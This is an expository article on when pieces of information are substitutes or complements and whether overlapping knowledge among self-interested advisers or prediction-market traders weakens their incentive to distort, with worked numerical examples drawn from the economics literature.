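# Information substitutes among informed senders: when overlapping knowledge weakens the incentive to distort

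## Several informed senders, one receiver: the question and the basic terms

Two pieces of information are substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements when each is worth more. The terms come from the economics of goods, where tea and coffee are substitutes and left and right shoes are complements. Economists and computer scientists have applied them to information to study prediction markets, data purchases and, more recently, advice from people or machines with a stake in what the listener does. If several such advisers know much the same thing, are they more likely to be honest, and does the listener end up better informed?

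Suppose a hospital pharmacist must decide whether to stock a new drug. She hears from the manufacturer's representative, a consultant who helped run the trial, and a specialist whose clinic gets a grant if the hospital buys. All three have read most of the same trial data, each knows a little that the others don't, and each has a stake in her decision. The overlap could discourage misreporting, because the others could contradict an adviser who distorts the trial. But if all three want the sale, they may not contradict one another, and three recommendations based on the same trial may be hardly more useful than one.

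Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, use a more everyday example, a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at a cloudy sky both help her predict rain, but once she has one, the other probably adds less. By contrast, temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense) are each a weak guide to rain alone. Rain is likely when the two are close together, and she needs both numbers to see that.

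Whether two sources of information are substitutes or complements depends partly on the decision they inform, so a claim that they overlap is incomplete unless it names that decision. If the commuter is choosing how warmly to dress, Chen and Waggoner point out, temperature and dew point may become substitutes, because either one gives her a fair idea of how the air will feel. The share prices of two technology firms are probably substitutes for an investor considering a fund that tracks the whole sector, and complements for an investor choosing between those two firms.

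### The basic game

The *state* is the fact the receiver wants to know, such as whether the drug works. A *signal* is information held by one party that correlates with the state. Each *sender* holds a signal and sends a report to the *receiver*, who hears the reports and acts. All of them start from the same *prior*, the probabilities before anyone has seen anything. When they learn something, they use Bayes' rule to update to a *posterior*, the probabilities given what they have learned. The *value of a signal* is how much observing it raises the expected payoff of someone who then decides optimally. A signal that could never change the decision has no value by itself.

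The setup so far does not require senders to tell the truth. To predict what they will do, theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. When players have private signals and judge their gains in expectation, this is usually called a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Senders need not be honest in equilibrium, and a game may have several equilibria. Suppose the pharmacist's advisers praise the drug whatever the trial showed. She learns to ignore them, and because she ignores them, no single adviser gains by becoming honest. This equilibrium is useless to her, and it exists even if the advisers have exactly the same information.

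Much depends on whether senders decide how to communicate before or after they see their signals. In *cheap talk*, senders see their signals first and then send costless messages that nobody can verify. Under *commitment*, a sender makes a binding choice, before seeing the signal, of how messages will depend on it. *Information design*, which usually assumes commitment, studies how someone who controls what others learn, but not what they do, can influence their choices. Bergemann and Morris (2019) survey the field in *Information Design* and concede that the commitment assumption may be problematic in many settings, but some real arrangements come close to it. A prosecutor who may never find out whether a defendant is guilty can still set up an investigation that will turn up different evidence if the defendant is guilty than if not. A doctor who picks a diagnostic test fixes its accuracy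 before anyone knows the result.

Two benchmarks help us judge how well the receiver does. The *pooled estimate* is what a Bayesian would believe after seeing every party's signal. The *first-best utility* is the receiver's expected payoff if she saw all those signals herself, which is the most that communication can give her.

### Two examples to carry along

In the first example, the state is whether an event with a 50% probability occurs. Each of two forecasters has a signal that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent given the state, so someone who knew the state would learn nothing about one forecaster's errors from the other's. One "yes" signal raises the probability of the event from 50% to 80%, and two raise it to 16/17, or about 94%. If the forecasters disagree, which happens 32% of the time, their signals cancel and the probability returns to 50%. The pooled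 estimate can still be wrong when they agree, because in one of every 17 such cases both signals are wrong.

In the second example, the signals are two independent fair bits, and the state is their "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees one bit still considers both states equally likely, while someone who sees both bits knows the state.

The table gives the receiver's results under two decision problems. In one she guesses the state. In the other she states a probability, and her loss is the squared distance between that probability and the true state (1 or 0).

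| What the receiver knows | Forecasters: correct guesses | Forecasters: average squared error | XOR: correct guesses | XOR: average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| One signal | 80% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Both signals | 80% | 0.12 | 100% | 0 |

The forecasters' signals are substitutes both for guessing and for estimating the probability. The second signal adds no value for the guess. If it agrees with the first, the receiver's guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, either guess is equally likely to be right. For the probability, the second signal adds some value, but less than half as much as the first. With the XOR bits, all the value comes from the second signal, whichever bit that is.

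The forecasters are substitutes partly because the prior is fair. Chen and Waggoner consider the same forecasters when the event starts at 90%, and find that under squared error they are no longer substitutes. The reason is easy to see when the receiver simply guesses "yes" or "no". One "no" signal lowers the probability to 69%, and she still guesses "yes", so neither signal alone is useful to her. Two "no" signals lower it to 36%, and she switches. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove that for choices among finitely many actions, if a source cannot by itself change the receiver's action, observing it never lowers the value of another source, and may raise it. Even two sources that can each change the decision may be complements if they bear on different choices (drug A or nothing, drug B or nothing).

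### Two claims about overlap

People who say that overlapping knowledge is good for honesty or accuracy tend to conflate two claims. The *incentive claim* is that overlap reduces what a sender gains by distorting (lying, shading the truth or withholding information). The *pooling claim* is that when the parties are honest, overlap makes their exchange converge on the pooled estimate.

The best-known form of the incentive claim comes from Chen and Waggoner's work on prediction markets. Traders take turns moving a public forecast, and each earns the improvement in its score once the outcome is known. Suppose one of the two 80% forecasters can trade both before and after the other. If she reveals her signal at once, she earns 0.09, the expected reduction in squared error. If she waits until the other has revealed his, she can earn only about 0.04, so she does better to go first. The holder of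 an XOR bit does better to wait, because revealing it earns her nothing until the other bit is public and the full improvement afterward. Chen and Waggoner prove more generally that under a strong form of substitutes, traders in every equilibrium rush to reveal what they know, and under a strong form of complements they delay as long as they can.

Their theorem concerns withholding in a market that pays for accuracy, so it doesn't cover the pharmacist's advisers, who profit from the sale. The advisers' case needs a separate argument about what a lone liar stands to lose, and the equilibrium of empty praise shows that this argument can't be taken for granted. Overlap can even strengthen the incentive to distort. A sender rewarded only for standing out from the others has more reason to embellish the more they all know in common.

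The pooling claim comes from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021). They consider two honest Bayesians who take turns stating their current estimates. Robert Aumann and Scott Aaronson had already shown that such a pair can reach agreement this way, and Aaronson had shown that the amount of communication needed for approximate agreement does not depend on how much they know. But the estimate they agree on can be inaccurate. With the XOR bits, both parties say one half and stop, although the pooled estimate is 0 or 1. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the signals satisfy a suitable version of the substitutes condition, two parties who nearly agree are also close to the pooled estimate. The 80% forecasters are an easy case. The first says "80%", which reveals her signal, and the second combines it with his own and answers with the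 pooled estimate, "94%" or "50%".

Honest conversation can still work when the pieces of information are complements. Two people who each hold one bit of an XOR could tell each other their bits. The problem arises when they share their conclusions but not their evidence, as busy experts often do.

The pooling result assumes honesty rather than deriving it. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that traders behave strategically and may withhold what they know until revealing it is more profitable. They leave open which conditions would make following the honest procedure an equilibrium and make the resulting agreement accurate. The two theorems also use different strengthenings of the basic condition, so a case that satisfies one strengthening may not satisfy the other.

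### Overlap between whom?

"The advisers' information overlaps" can mean that it overlaps with each other's or with that of the person they are advising. If three advisers have read the same confidential trial report, their information overlaps entirely with each other's, but perhaps not at all with that of the pharmacist they are advising, who hasn't seen the report.

Overlap among senders lets the receiver check one report against another. Overlap between a sender and the receiver works more directly, because she can use what she already knows to discount part of what she hears. Bergemann and Morris argue that a designer who commits is less able to steer receivers who already know more, because the designer controls less of the information they end up with.

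What a result means by "assumes substitutes" therefore depends on which signals the assumption compares. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models a user consulting several competing AI systems. All the senders observe the same things, so their information overlaps completely. The paper's substitutes condition instead compares the user's own information with the senders'. It is used, as in the pooling claim, to show that honest conversation with a single well-aligned sender would bring the user close to the pooled estimate. The pressure on self-interested senders comes from a separate assumption about how the senders' interests balance out against the user's.

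Three facts are needed to tell which theorem, if any, covers a real case and whether overlap helps in it. The first is whether the senders' signals are substitutes, meaning that each would be worth less to someone who had the others. This depends on the decision, the receiver's current beliefs, and which senders' signals are being considered. The second is what the senders gain from. Two forecasters with identical signals are in different games if one earns more when her forecast proves right and the other earns more when his report matches his colleagues'. A salesman, who gains from a sale, is in a different game from both. The third fact is whether the senders can commit to how they will report before they see their signals.

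## Checking whether signals are substitutes for the decision at hand

Checking whether signals are substitutes requires three inputs: the receiver's payoff from each option in each state, the prior, and the probability of every combination of signals in each state. The examples of the 80% forecasters and the XOR bits specify all three, so the check is just arithmetic. With real advisers, the signal probabilities usually have to be estimated from data, which is harder than any step of the check.

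### What a set of signals is worth

Let d stand for a decision, e for the state, and u(d, e) for the receiver's payoff. Chen and Waggoner write the expected payoff of a receiver who observes a signal A and then decides optimally as

V(A) = E[ max over d of E[ u(d, e) | A ] ]

For each value signal A might take, the receiver picks the decision with the highest expected payoff under the updated probabilities. V(A) is the average of those payoffs, weighted by the probability of each signal value. V(none) is her expected payoff when she decides on the prior alone, so the value of signal A is V(A) − V(none). V(A, B) is her expected payoff when she sees both signals. It can't be lower than V(A), because she can ignore B.

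Two signals are substitutes for the decision if

V(A) − V(none) ≥ V(A, B) − V(B)

and complements if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what A adds for someone who knows nothing, and the right side is what it adds for someone who has B. Moving the terms around gives V(A) + V(B) ≥ V(A, B) + V(none), which has a homely reading. If the signals are substitutes, the receiver would rather have one of them, chosen by a coin toss, than toss a coin for both or neither. Someone guessing a fair event with the 80% forecasters is right 80% of the time with one of them, and only 65% of the time on average if she gambles on both or neither.

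With more than two signals, the inequality has to hold for every pair, given any set S of other signals the receiver might already have: V(S, A) + V(S, B) ≥ V(S, A, B) + V(S). Signals that meet this condition are *weak substitutes*. Ten signals require checking 11,520 inequalities. Testing each pair on its own is not enough, because signals can be substitutes in every pair but not as a group. For example, if a third 80% forecaster, again with independent errors, is added to the guessing problem, the second still adds nothing, but the third raises the share of correct guesses from 80% to 89.6% because the receiver can now follow the majority.

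### The same forecasters, different decisions

Suppose the receiver states a probability and her payoff is minus the squared error. She does best by stating the probability she believes, p, and her expected squared error is then p(1 − p), the variance of the state. This is 0.25 at the prior and 0.16 after one signal. After two signals, it is 16/289, or about 0.055, in the 68% of cases where the forecasters agree, and 0.25 in the rest. The average after two signals is about 0.118. The first signal is therefore worth 0.09 and the second about 0.042, so they are substitutes.

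Now suppose she chooses instead between abstaining, which yields 0, and a risky act that earns 1 if the event occurs and loses 9 if it doesn't. Acting has an expected payoff of p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9, so she needs to be more than 90% sure. One "yes" raises her belief only to 80%, so she abstains whatever a single forecaster reports, and one signal is worth 0. Two "yes" signals raise it to 16/17, where acting has an expected payoff of 7/17. This happens 34% of the time, so the pair is worth 0.34 × 7/17 = 0.14, and the forecasters are now complements.

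For possible losses between 1 and 16, the two signals are substitutes up to a loss of 8/3 and complements beyond that. A loss of 8/3 corresponds to needing about 73% confidence before acting. The forecasters' signals are therefore complements for a receiver who needs 75% confidence, even though either signal alone could persuade her. If she needs more than 94%, even two "yes" signals are not enough, so their information is worthless to her.

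Whether signals are substitutes also depends on how the receiver scores errors. With the 90% prior, the forecasters are mild complements under squared error but substitutes under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

| Prior | Decision | First signal adds | Second signal adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | State a probability, squared error | 0.090 | 0.042 | Substitutes |
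| 50% | Act for +1 or −2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Substitutes |
| 50% | Act for +1 or −9 | 0 | 0.14 | Complements |
| 90% | State a probability, squared error | 0.015 | 0.019 | Complements |
| 90% | State a probability, logarithmic score | 0.105 bits | 0.085 bits | Substitutes |

These figures are averages over the other signal's possible values, and a signal's value in the receiver's actual case can differ from the average. With a prior of 70% and squared error, a forecaster's signal is worth 0.067 to a receiver who has heard nothing and, on average, 0.039 to one who has heard the other forecaster. But if the other forecaster said "no", the signal is worth 0.080, more than it was at the start, because the "no" leaves the receiver close to even odds. Chen and Waggoner define a stricter pointwise version of substitutes that excludes such cases, and use it for a buyer who decides after each result which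 signal to buy next.

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, called two signals substitutes if each becomes less valuable when the other is available, in all decision problems. They tied this to a Blackwell comparison, which ranks one source of information above another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it. Suppose one fair coin toss determines which of the two signals a person sees, and another determines whether they see both or neither. The signals are substitutes if everyone, whatever their decision, would do at least as well with the first toss as with the second.

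The 80% forecasters fail Börgers and colleagues' definition because their signals are complements for the decision whether to take the risky act. Chen and Waggoner object that most pairs of signals would fail it, and instead define substitutes relative to one decision problem and one prior. They also differ from Börgers and colleagues on what happens when someone reveals only part of a signal, which matters when the signals belong to people with their own interests.

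### Uncertainty and movement of belief

For each decision in the table, the check uses only G(q), the receiver's best expected payoff when she assigns probability q to the event. The expected payoff of each option available to her is a straight line in q. G follows whichever line is highest, so it is convex (it curves or bends upward). V(A) is the average of G over the beliefs to which A might lead.

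Chen and Waggoner point out that every decision problem is equivalent to a *proper scoring rule*, a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecast is honest. The decision maker asks the forecaster for her probability, takes the decision that would be best if it were correct, and pays her the resulting payoff. She can't expect to gain by misreporting, because an honest report already leads to the decision that is best given her beliefs. Results about scoring rules therefore also apply to ordinary decisions such as stocking a drug.

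The negative of G, h = −G, is a measure of uncertainty that Chen and Waggoner call a *generalized entropy*. They require only that information never raises it on average. For squared error, h is the variance; for the logarithmic score, it is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure in information theory; and for a plain guess, it is the probability of guessing wrong, up to a constant. Signals are substitutes if each reduces h by less the more the receiver already knows. Measuring the overlap between two sources in bits uses Shannon's entropy as h, so it tests whether they are substitutes for a receiver who cares about the logarithmic score. The 90% prior in the table shows that the answer can be the opposite for a receiver who cares about squared error.

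The other equivalent form measures how far beliefs move. The *Bregman divergence* of G is

D(p, q) = G(p) − [ G(q) + G′(q)(p − q) ]

where G′(q) is the slope of G at q. It is the payoff the receiver gives up by deciding as if her probability were q when it should be p. For squared error it is simply (p − q)², and for the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Chen and Waggoner prove that the value of B to someone who has A equals the average divergence between her belief after both signals and her belief after A alone. Substitutes are then signals that move her less, on this measure, the more she knows.

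For the forecasters with a fair prior, the first signal always moves the probability by 0.3, so the squared move is 0.09. The second signal moves it from 80% to 94% with probability 0.68 and back to 50% with probability 0.32. The average squared move is 0.68 × 0.020 + 0.32 × 0.09, or about 0.042, as before. With the XOR bits, the first signal does not move the belief and the second moves it by 0.5, so the squared moves are 0 and 0.25.

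This form also explains why the risky act reverses the result. Its G is flat at zero up to 90% and then climbs steeply. Changes in belief within the flat stretch are worth nothing, and one forecaster alone never moves the receiver's belief out of it. Chen and Waggoner say that, in general, the outcome depends on how far each further signal moves beliefs and on where G is most curved. Signals tend to be substitutes when the decision is sensitive near the prior and less so at extreme beliefs, and complements when the decision depends on near-certainty.

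### When senders can reveal part of what they know

The definition of weak substitutes assumes that someone has either all of a signal or none of it. This fits a buyer choosing which data sets to license, but it fits advisers less well, because an adviser can disclose the main finding and withhold the details, and the receiver may already know part of what the adviser knows.

Frongillo and colleagues give an example in which two parties both see the result of a coin toss, and each also gets a private bit. After heads, the bits match 90% of the time. After tails, they differ 90% of the time. The state is the XOR of the bits. One party's signal, which consists of the coin and that party's bit, moves the probability that the state is 1 from 50% to either 10% or 90%. This change comes entirely from the coin. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the first signal is worth 0.16. The other party's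 signal then reveals the state and is worth the remaining 0.09. Because 0.09 is less than 0.16, the signals are weak substitutes.

But suppose the result of the toss is public. The remaining uncertainty depends on the XOR of the two private bits, so one bit alone is worth 0 and adding the second is worth 0.09. The two parties start out agreeing on either 10% or 90%, and they are on the wrong side one time in ten, even though together they know the answer. Something similar could happen with the pharmacist's advisers if they share the headline result of a trial and each holds half of the detail that would qualify it. The weak test would not detect that detail because it picks up only the headline result they share.

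An example from Chen and Waggoner also shows that whether signals are substitutes can depend on the receiver's incentives. Two signals share one component, and each also contains one bit of an XOR. The receiver earns separate points for predicting the shared component and the XOR. A tiny change in the points turns the signals from weak substitutes into weak complements. A seller who holds one of the signals can also hide either the shared component or his bit, making what he offers a substitute or a complement for what the buyer already has. Three stricter versions of the substitutes condition deal with this kind of partial disclosure.

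*Moderate substitutes* applies the test to any fact about a signal as well as to the whole signal, such as whether a barometer reads above or below 30. Let A′ be such a partial disclosure of A. The condition is

V(A′, B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A, B) − V(A)

so that B is worth at least as much to someone who knows part of A as to someone who knows all of it. *Strong substitutes* extends this to noisy disclosures, such as the barometer reading plus a random error. It is the natural version for a strategic sender, whose reports may be any random function of what he knows, and it is the one behind Chen and Waggoner's theorem about prediction markets.

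The *rectangle substitutes* condition, from Frongillo and colleagues, restricts both signals at once. One party's possible signals form the rows of a grid, and the other's form the columns. Any choice of some rows and some columns is a rectangle, which represents what an onlooker might know partway through a conversation. The weak condition must hold within every rectangle. Under squared error, learning A must move the belief of someone who has B by no more, in average squared distance, than it moves the belief of an onlooker who has neither. The paper also extends the definition to other Bregman divergences and allows the inequality to fail by up to a small amount δ, on average over any division of the grid into rectangles. In the coin example, the inequality fails by 0.09, which is all the uncertainty that was left.

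For two signals, the rectangle version implies the moderate version, which covers only rectangles that restrict one of the two parties, but it does not imply the strong version. If both signals are binary, a rectangle either keeps both values of a signal or fixes the signal at one value. Once either signal is fixed, the two sides of the inequality V(A) + V(B) ≥ V(A, B) + V(none) are equal, so only the full grid is left to check. The weak, moderate and rectangle versions therefore all reduce to this inequality on the full grid.

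The strong version can still fail. For the act that earns 1 or loses 2, the first signal is worth 0.20 and the second adds 0.08, so the single inequality holds. But suppose the first forecaster blurs her report, saying "no" whenever she sees "no" and also two of every seven times she sees "yes". The second forecaster's signal then adds only about 0.057, compared with 0.08 after a full report. If the two were paid in turn for their contributions, this reduction could give the first forecaster a reason to blur.

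| Version | Partial information it covers | Forecasters, squared error | Forecasters, act for +1 or −2 | Coin and bits, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None, only whole signals | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Moderate | Any fact about one signal | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Strong | Any fact about one signal, or a noisy version of it | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Rectangle | Facts about both signals at once | Holds | Holds | Fails |

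The forecasters column in this table assumes the fair prior. The forecasters' signals pass the strong test under squared error because a full report of one signal moves the probability to 20% or 80%, where the other signal is worth least, while any blurred version leaves it within that range.

### How much one silent sender can cost

Weak substitutes is enough for a simple limit on the damage that one sender can do by keeping quiet. Number the senders from 1 to n, and let the receiver collect their signals in that order. Her total gain is the sum of the steps:

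V(all) − V(none) = [V(1) − V(none)] + [V(1, 2) − V(1)] + … + [V(all) − V(all but n)]

Each bracket is what one sender's signal adds to those before it. Under weak substitutes, this is at least as much as the signal would add to everyone else's, which is V(all) − V(all but i) for sender i. Replacing every bracket with that smaller number gives

Sum over senders of [ V(all) − V(all but i) ] ≤ V(all) − V(none)

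The receiver's losses from each sender alone going silent therefore add up to at most the total value of the information. With ten senders, the average loss is at most a tenth of that total.

| Example | Loss if one sender is silent | Sum of the losses | Total value | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters, squared error | 0.042 | 0.085 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Forecasters, guess | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
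| Forecasters, act for +1 or −9 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 | No |
| XOR bits, squared error | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | No |

Complements break the limit because each sender can destroy the same value by himself, as when either holder of an XOR bit can leave the receiver with nothing. But signals can stay within the limit without being substitutes. With three forecasters and a plain guess, the losses sum to 0.288, less than the total value of 0.396, yet the three signals aren't substitutes.

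The limit applies to distortion as well as silence if the receiver understands how the sender distorts, because his report then leaves her no worse off than his silence would. But a lie she believes can do more harm than silence. Suppose one of the 80% forecasters reverses his signal and the receiver takes both reports at face value. Her average squared error is about 0.31, compared with 0.16 if he had stayed silent and 0.25 if nobody had advised her.

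The limit also does not cover several senders who withhold together. Under weak substitutes, the receiver's loss from their joint silence is at least the sum of the losses from their separate silences, and often much more. In the forecasters' case, the receiver loses 0.042 if either one alone keeps quiet and 0.132 if both do. If the pharmacist's three advisers had all read the same report and knew nothing else, she would lose nothing if one of them withheld it, but all three together could keep her from learning anything.

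Also, the limit is on the receiver's loss, but a sender's temptation to distort depends on his own gain. If a small shift in the pharmacist's belief is enough to make the sale, the manufacturer's representative may gain a great deal from a distortion that causes her only a small squared-error loss.

### What the structure of the signals can settle

Some statistical patterns determine whether signals are substitutes for a whole family of decisions. The two most useful are easy to confuse. Signals are *conditionally independent* if, like those of the two forecasters, they are unrelated once the state is known. Chen and Waggoner prove that such signals are strong substitutes under the logarithmic score, whatever the prior. Two noisy measurements of the same thing are usually closer to substitutes than to complements. Signals are *independent* if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other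 even when the state is unknown. These are strong complements under both the logarithmic score and squared error.

Neither pattern holds for every decision. In the example with the 90% prior, the conditionally independent forecasters' signals were not substitutes under squared error. For independent signals, Chen and Waggoner use an event that occurs if at least one of two fair bits is 1. Their decision is equivalent to choosing whether to act, where acting earns 0.25 if the event occurs and loses 0.75 if it doesn't. One bit is worth 1/8 and both together are worth 3/16, less than twice as much, so the independent bits are substitutes for this decision.

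Correlation between the signals doesn't show that they are substitutes either. Suppose one adviser has a company's sales figures, which an accounting error has distorted, and another knows the size of the error but nothing about sales. Their signals are correlated, perhaps strongly. But the second adviser's information is useless alone and valuable to anyone who has seen the figures, so the signals are complements.

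Almost no signals are substitutes for every decision. Chen and Waggoner's argument generalizes the risky act. It uses a decision whose G is zero at all the beliefs the receiver could reach with a single signal, and at every mixture of them, but rises outside that region. No signal has any value alone for this decision. If several together can ever move her outside the region, they have some value as a group, so they are complements. Signals avoid this only if each can, at least sometimes, take the receiver as far by itself as all of them could together. Copies of one signal meet this condition, and Chen and Waggoner call such cases trivial.

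Some nontrivial signals are also substitutes for every decision. Suppose two researchers search separately for a document that would settle whether the drug works, and each finds it half the time by pure luck. For any decision, the first search is worth half as much as certainty, and the second adds half of the remaining value, or a quarter. Chen and Waggoner state that only trivial signals pass the moderate test for every decision, but their proof relies on revealing a fact about several signals at once, such as whether both searches succeeded, which neither researcher could disclose alone. If each disclosure is about only one signal, the two searches pass even the strong test, because anything learned from the first, however partial or noisy, can only reduce the remaining value. They don't pass the rectangle test for every decision. Once it is known that neither researcher has found proof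 that the drug fails, two unsuccessful searches may cast enough doubt on the drug to change a decision that one would not.

Some signals are complements for every decision, but they have a very particular form. Chen and Waggoner showed that two independent bits whose XOR is the state are complements for every decision, as long as each bit is 1 with a probability between 25% and 75%. *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes* (Anunrojwong, 2018) later proved a near converse. Suppose that binary signals together determine the state, every combination of them can occur, and none is irrelevant. If they are complements for every decision, the state must be their XOR or its opposite. The paper extends the result to states that also depend on chance. For the signals to remain complements whatever the odds involved, the state must be the XOR, its opposite, or a random switch between the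 two.

The condition that every combination can occur matters because Anunrojwong's calculations show further pairs of signals that are complements for every decision when one combination is impossible. For example, suppose two binary signals are never both 0, the other three combinations are equally likely, and the event occurs when both signals are 1. Under squared error, the first signal learned is worth 0.056 and the second adds 0.167. The signals are complements for every other decision as well.

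These results limit what redesigning the rewards can achieve. A person who pays forecasters can choose the scoring rule, and with it G, but not what the forecasters know. Sometimes changing the rule is enough. With the 90% prior, replacing squared error with the logarithmic score turns the forecasters' signals from complements into substitutes. But no scoring rule makes the XOR bits substitutes, except in the empty sense that all signals are substitutes for a decision with only one option. Complements are easier to produce. Chen and Waggoner show that for every set of signals without a trivial component, some decision makes the signals complements.

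For signals between these extremes, Anunrojwong shows that linear programming, a standard optimization method, can determine whether a suitable scoring rule exists. The unknowns are the values of G at each belief the receiver might reach. The substitutes inequalities are linear in those values, as are the requirements that G be convex and not constant. Any solution to the program is a scoring rule that works. The main obstacle is the program's size, because n binary signals can produce up to 3ⁿ different beliefs, which is 9 for two signals and 59,049 for ten. However, Anunrojwong finds that independent and conditionally independent signals allow efficient solutions. A better scoring rule changes what the forecasters earn for revealing but not the receiver's own decision, so the pharmacist who needs near-certainty before stocking the drug will still find that her advisers' reports are worth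 more together than apart.

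## If senders are paid for accurate forecasts and the outcome is later observed

A proper scoring rule gives a lone forecaster a reason to be honest. But a sponsor who uses one to pay ten people who have read the same trial report pays ten times for the same information. The economist Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule* has them share a single public forecast and pays each of them only for improving it. Theorists have proved most fully in this setting that overlapping knowledge weakens the incentive to distort. The rule requires an outcome that everyone eventually observes, such as whether a regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

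### How the market pays

The sponsor posts an opening probability, usually the prior. Traders then take turns, and each may move the public forecast to any value. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the forecast she left minus the score of the forecast she found. Under the logarithmic score this is

payment = log₂(probability she left on what happened) − log₂(probability she found on it)

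measured in bits, which the sponsor converts to money at a fixed rate.

Suppose the forecast opens at 50% and Alice and Bob, the two 80% forecasters, have both seen "yes". Alice moves the forecast to 80% and Bob moves it to 94%. If the event occurs, Alice receives 0.68 bits and Bob receives 0.23. If it doesn't, Alice owes 1.32 bits and Bob owes 1.77. Alice receives the score of the 80% forecast and Bob pays that same score, so the two cancel and the sponsor pays only the last forecast's score minus the first's. For a yes-or-no event that opens at 50%, the sponsor never pays more than one bit, however many people trade.

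Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) explain in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that without a subsidy to the market, rational, risk-neutral traders who share a prior would not trade at all, because an offer to bet is a sign that the other side knows something.

A trader who moves only once does best by posting her true belief. She can't change the score of the forecast already posted, and under a proper scoring rule her own forecast has the highest expected score when it matches her belief. A trader who will move again has to consider what the others will learn from her first move. She may *wait*, keeping her information until they have revealed theirs, or *bluff*, betting against her own information so that others make mistakes she can later correct at a profit.

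### Alice, Bob, Alice

The smallest market in which this matters has three moves, made by Alice, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob moves only once, so he is honest. Alice is honest on her last move but may not be on her first.

If Alice reveals her "yes" or "no" at once, she expects to earn 0.278 bits. Bob then expects to earn 0.182, and nothing remains for her last move. If she leaves the forecast at 50%, Bob expects to earn the 0.278 and she expects to earn the 0.182 at the end. Either way, the final forecast uses both signals, and their expected earnings total 0.461 bits. Alice therefore does best with the first move that leaves Bob the least.

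Alice could also blur her report by following her signal three times in four and reversing it otherwise, so that the forecast moves only to 65% or 35%. If Bob knows this is her strategy, she earns 0.206 in total. Bluffing with a completely false report is worse still. Even if Bob believes it, Alice loses 0.113 on average, because she loses more by posting the wrong forecast than she recovers by correcting his.

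Alice and Bob could instead have signals that are close to an XOR. Each holds a fair, independent bit. The event has a probability of 90% if only Alice has a 1, 85% if only Bob has a 1, 20% if both do, and 5% if neither does. Alice's bit alone moves the forecast only from 50% to 55% or 45%, but the two bits together are highly informative.

| Alice's first move | Her total, 80% forecasters (bits) | Her total, near-XOR bits (bits) |
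|---|---|---|
| Reveals her signal | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| Reveals it blurred | 0.206 | 0.372 |
| Leaves the forecast alone | 0.182 | 0.476 |
| Bluffs, and Bob believes her | −0.113 | 2.29 |

With these signals, Alice gains by waiting. She would gain even more by bluffing if Bob trusted her, because he would combine her false bit with his own and move the forecast far in the wrong direction. Bob wouldn't trust her once he understood her incentives, so the bluff in the last row isn't an equilibrium. But the row does show that honest first moves can't be an equilibrium here either.

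With exact XOR bits, the market fails in another way. If Alice waits, Bob leaves the forecast at 50% because one bit alone doesn't change the odds. Alice learns nothing from his forecast, and nobody earns anything. Waiting earns her a full bit only if Bob publishes his signal along with his forecast.

Chen and Waggoner exclude such cases by assuming that signals are *distinguishable*, meaning that for any set of signals, any two different combinations of values lead to different probabilities of the event. An XOR bit violates this assumption because both of its values lead to 50%. Read literally, the assumption also excludes the 80% forecasters, because "yes, no" and "no, yes" both lead to 50%. This violation doesn't matter in a market with two traders, because each knows one signal and can work out the other. Making one forecaster 81% accurate would satisfy the assumption.

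### The premium for going first

Under the logarithmic score, there is a simple formula for what Alice gains by going first. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, derive it from *mutual information*, written I(A; W), which is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about W. They show that a trader who reveals A when H is already public expects to earn exactly I(A; W | H), the mutual information given H. If A and B are Alice's and Bob's signals and W is the outcome, then

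I(A; W) − I(A; W | B) = I(A; B) − I(A; B | W)

The left side is what Alice earns by revealing first minus what she earns by revealing last. The right side is the information the two signals carry about each other minus the information they would carry about each other for someone who knew the outcome.

If the signals are conditionally independent given the outcome, the last term is zero, and Alice's premium for going first is I(A; B), the overlap between her signal and Bob's. For the 80% forecasters, this is 0.096 bits, the difference between 0.278 and 0.182. If the signals are unconditionally independent, I(A; B) is zero, and going first can't help her.

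Kong and Schoenebeck also rule out partial disclosure. Suppose Alice reveals some blurred part S of her signal first and the rest at the end. She earns I(S; W) + I(A; W | B, S). The signals remain conditionally independent after S is public, so knowing B can't make the rest of her signal more valuable, and

I(S; W) + I(A; W | B, S) ≤ I(S; W) + I(A; W | S) = I(A; W)

The right side is what she earns by revealing everything at once.

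This proof assumes that traders may hide information but do not lie. Chen and colleagues had already dealt with lying, observing that if Alice's forecast differs from the probability a person who knew her strategy would infer from it, Bob can profit just by correcting it. A first move that minimizes Bob's profit therefore leaves no such discrepancy. Among the moves that remain, the more Alice reveals, the less Bob earns. With conditionally independent signals, honest trading at the first opportunity is thus the only equilibrium, for any finite number of traders and moves.

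Chen and colleagues also explain how to recognize the two patterns in practice. Signals tend to be conditionally independent when the state is already settled and the signals are its effects. In their example, 1% of a batch of products break within a month if the materials are good and 10% if they are bad, and each customer sees only whether their own breaks. These customers should trade as early as they can. Signals tend to be independent when they are causes of the outcome, like voters' private intentions before an election, and in that case the voters should wait to trade.

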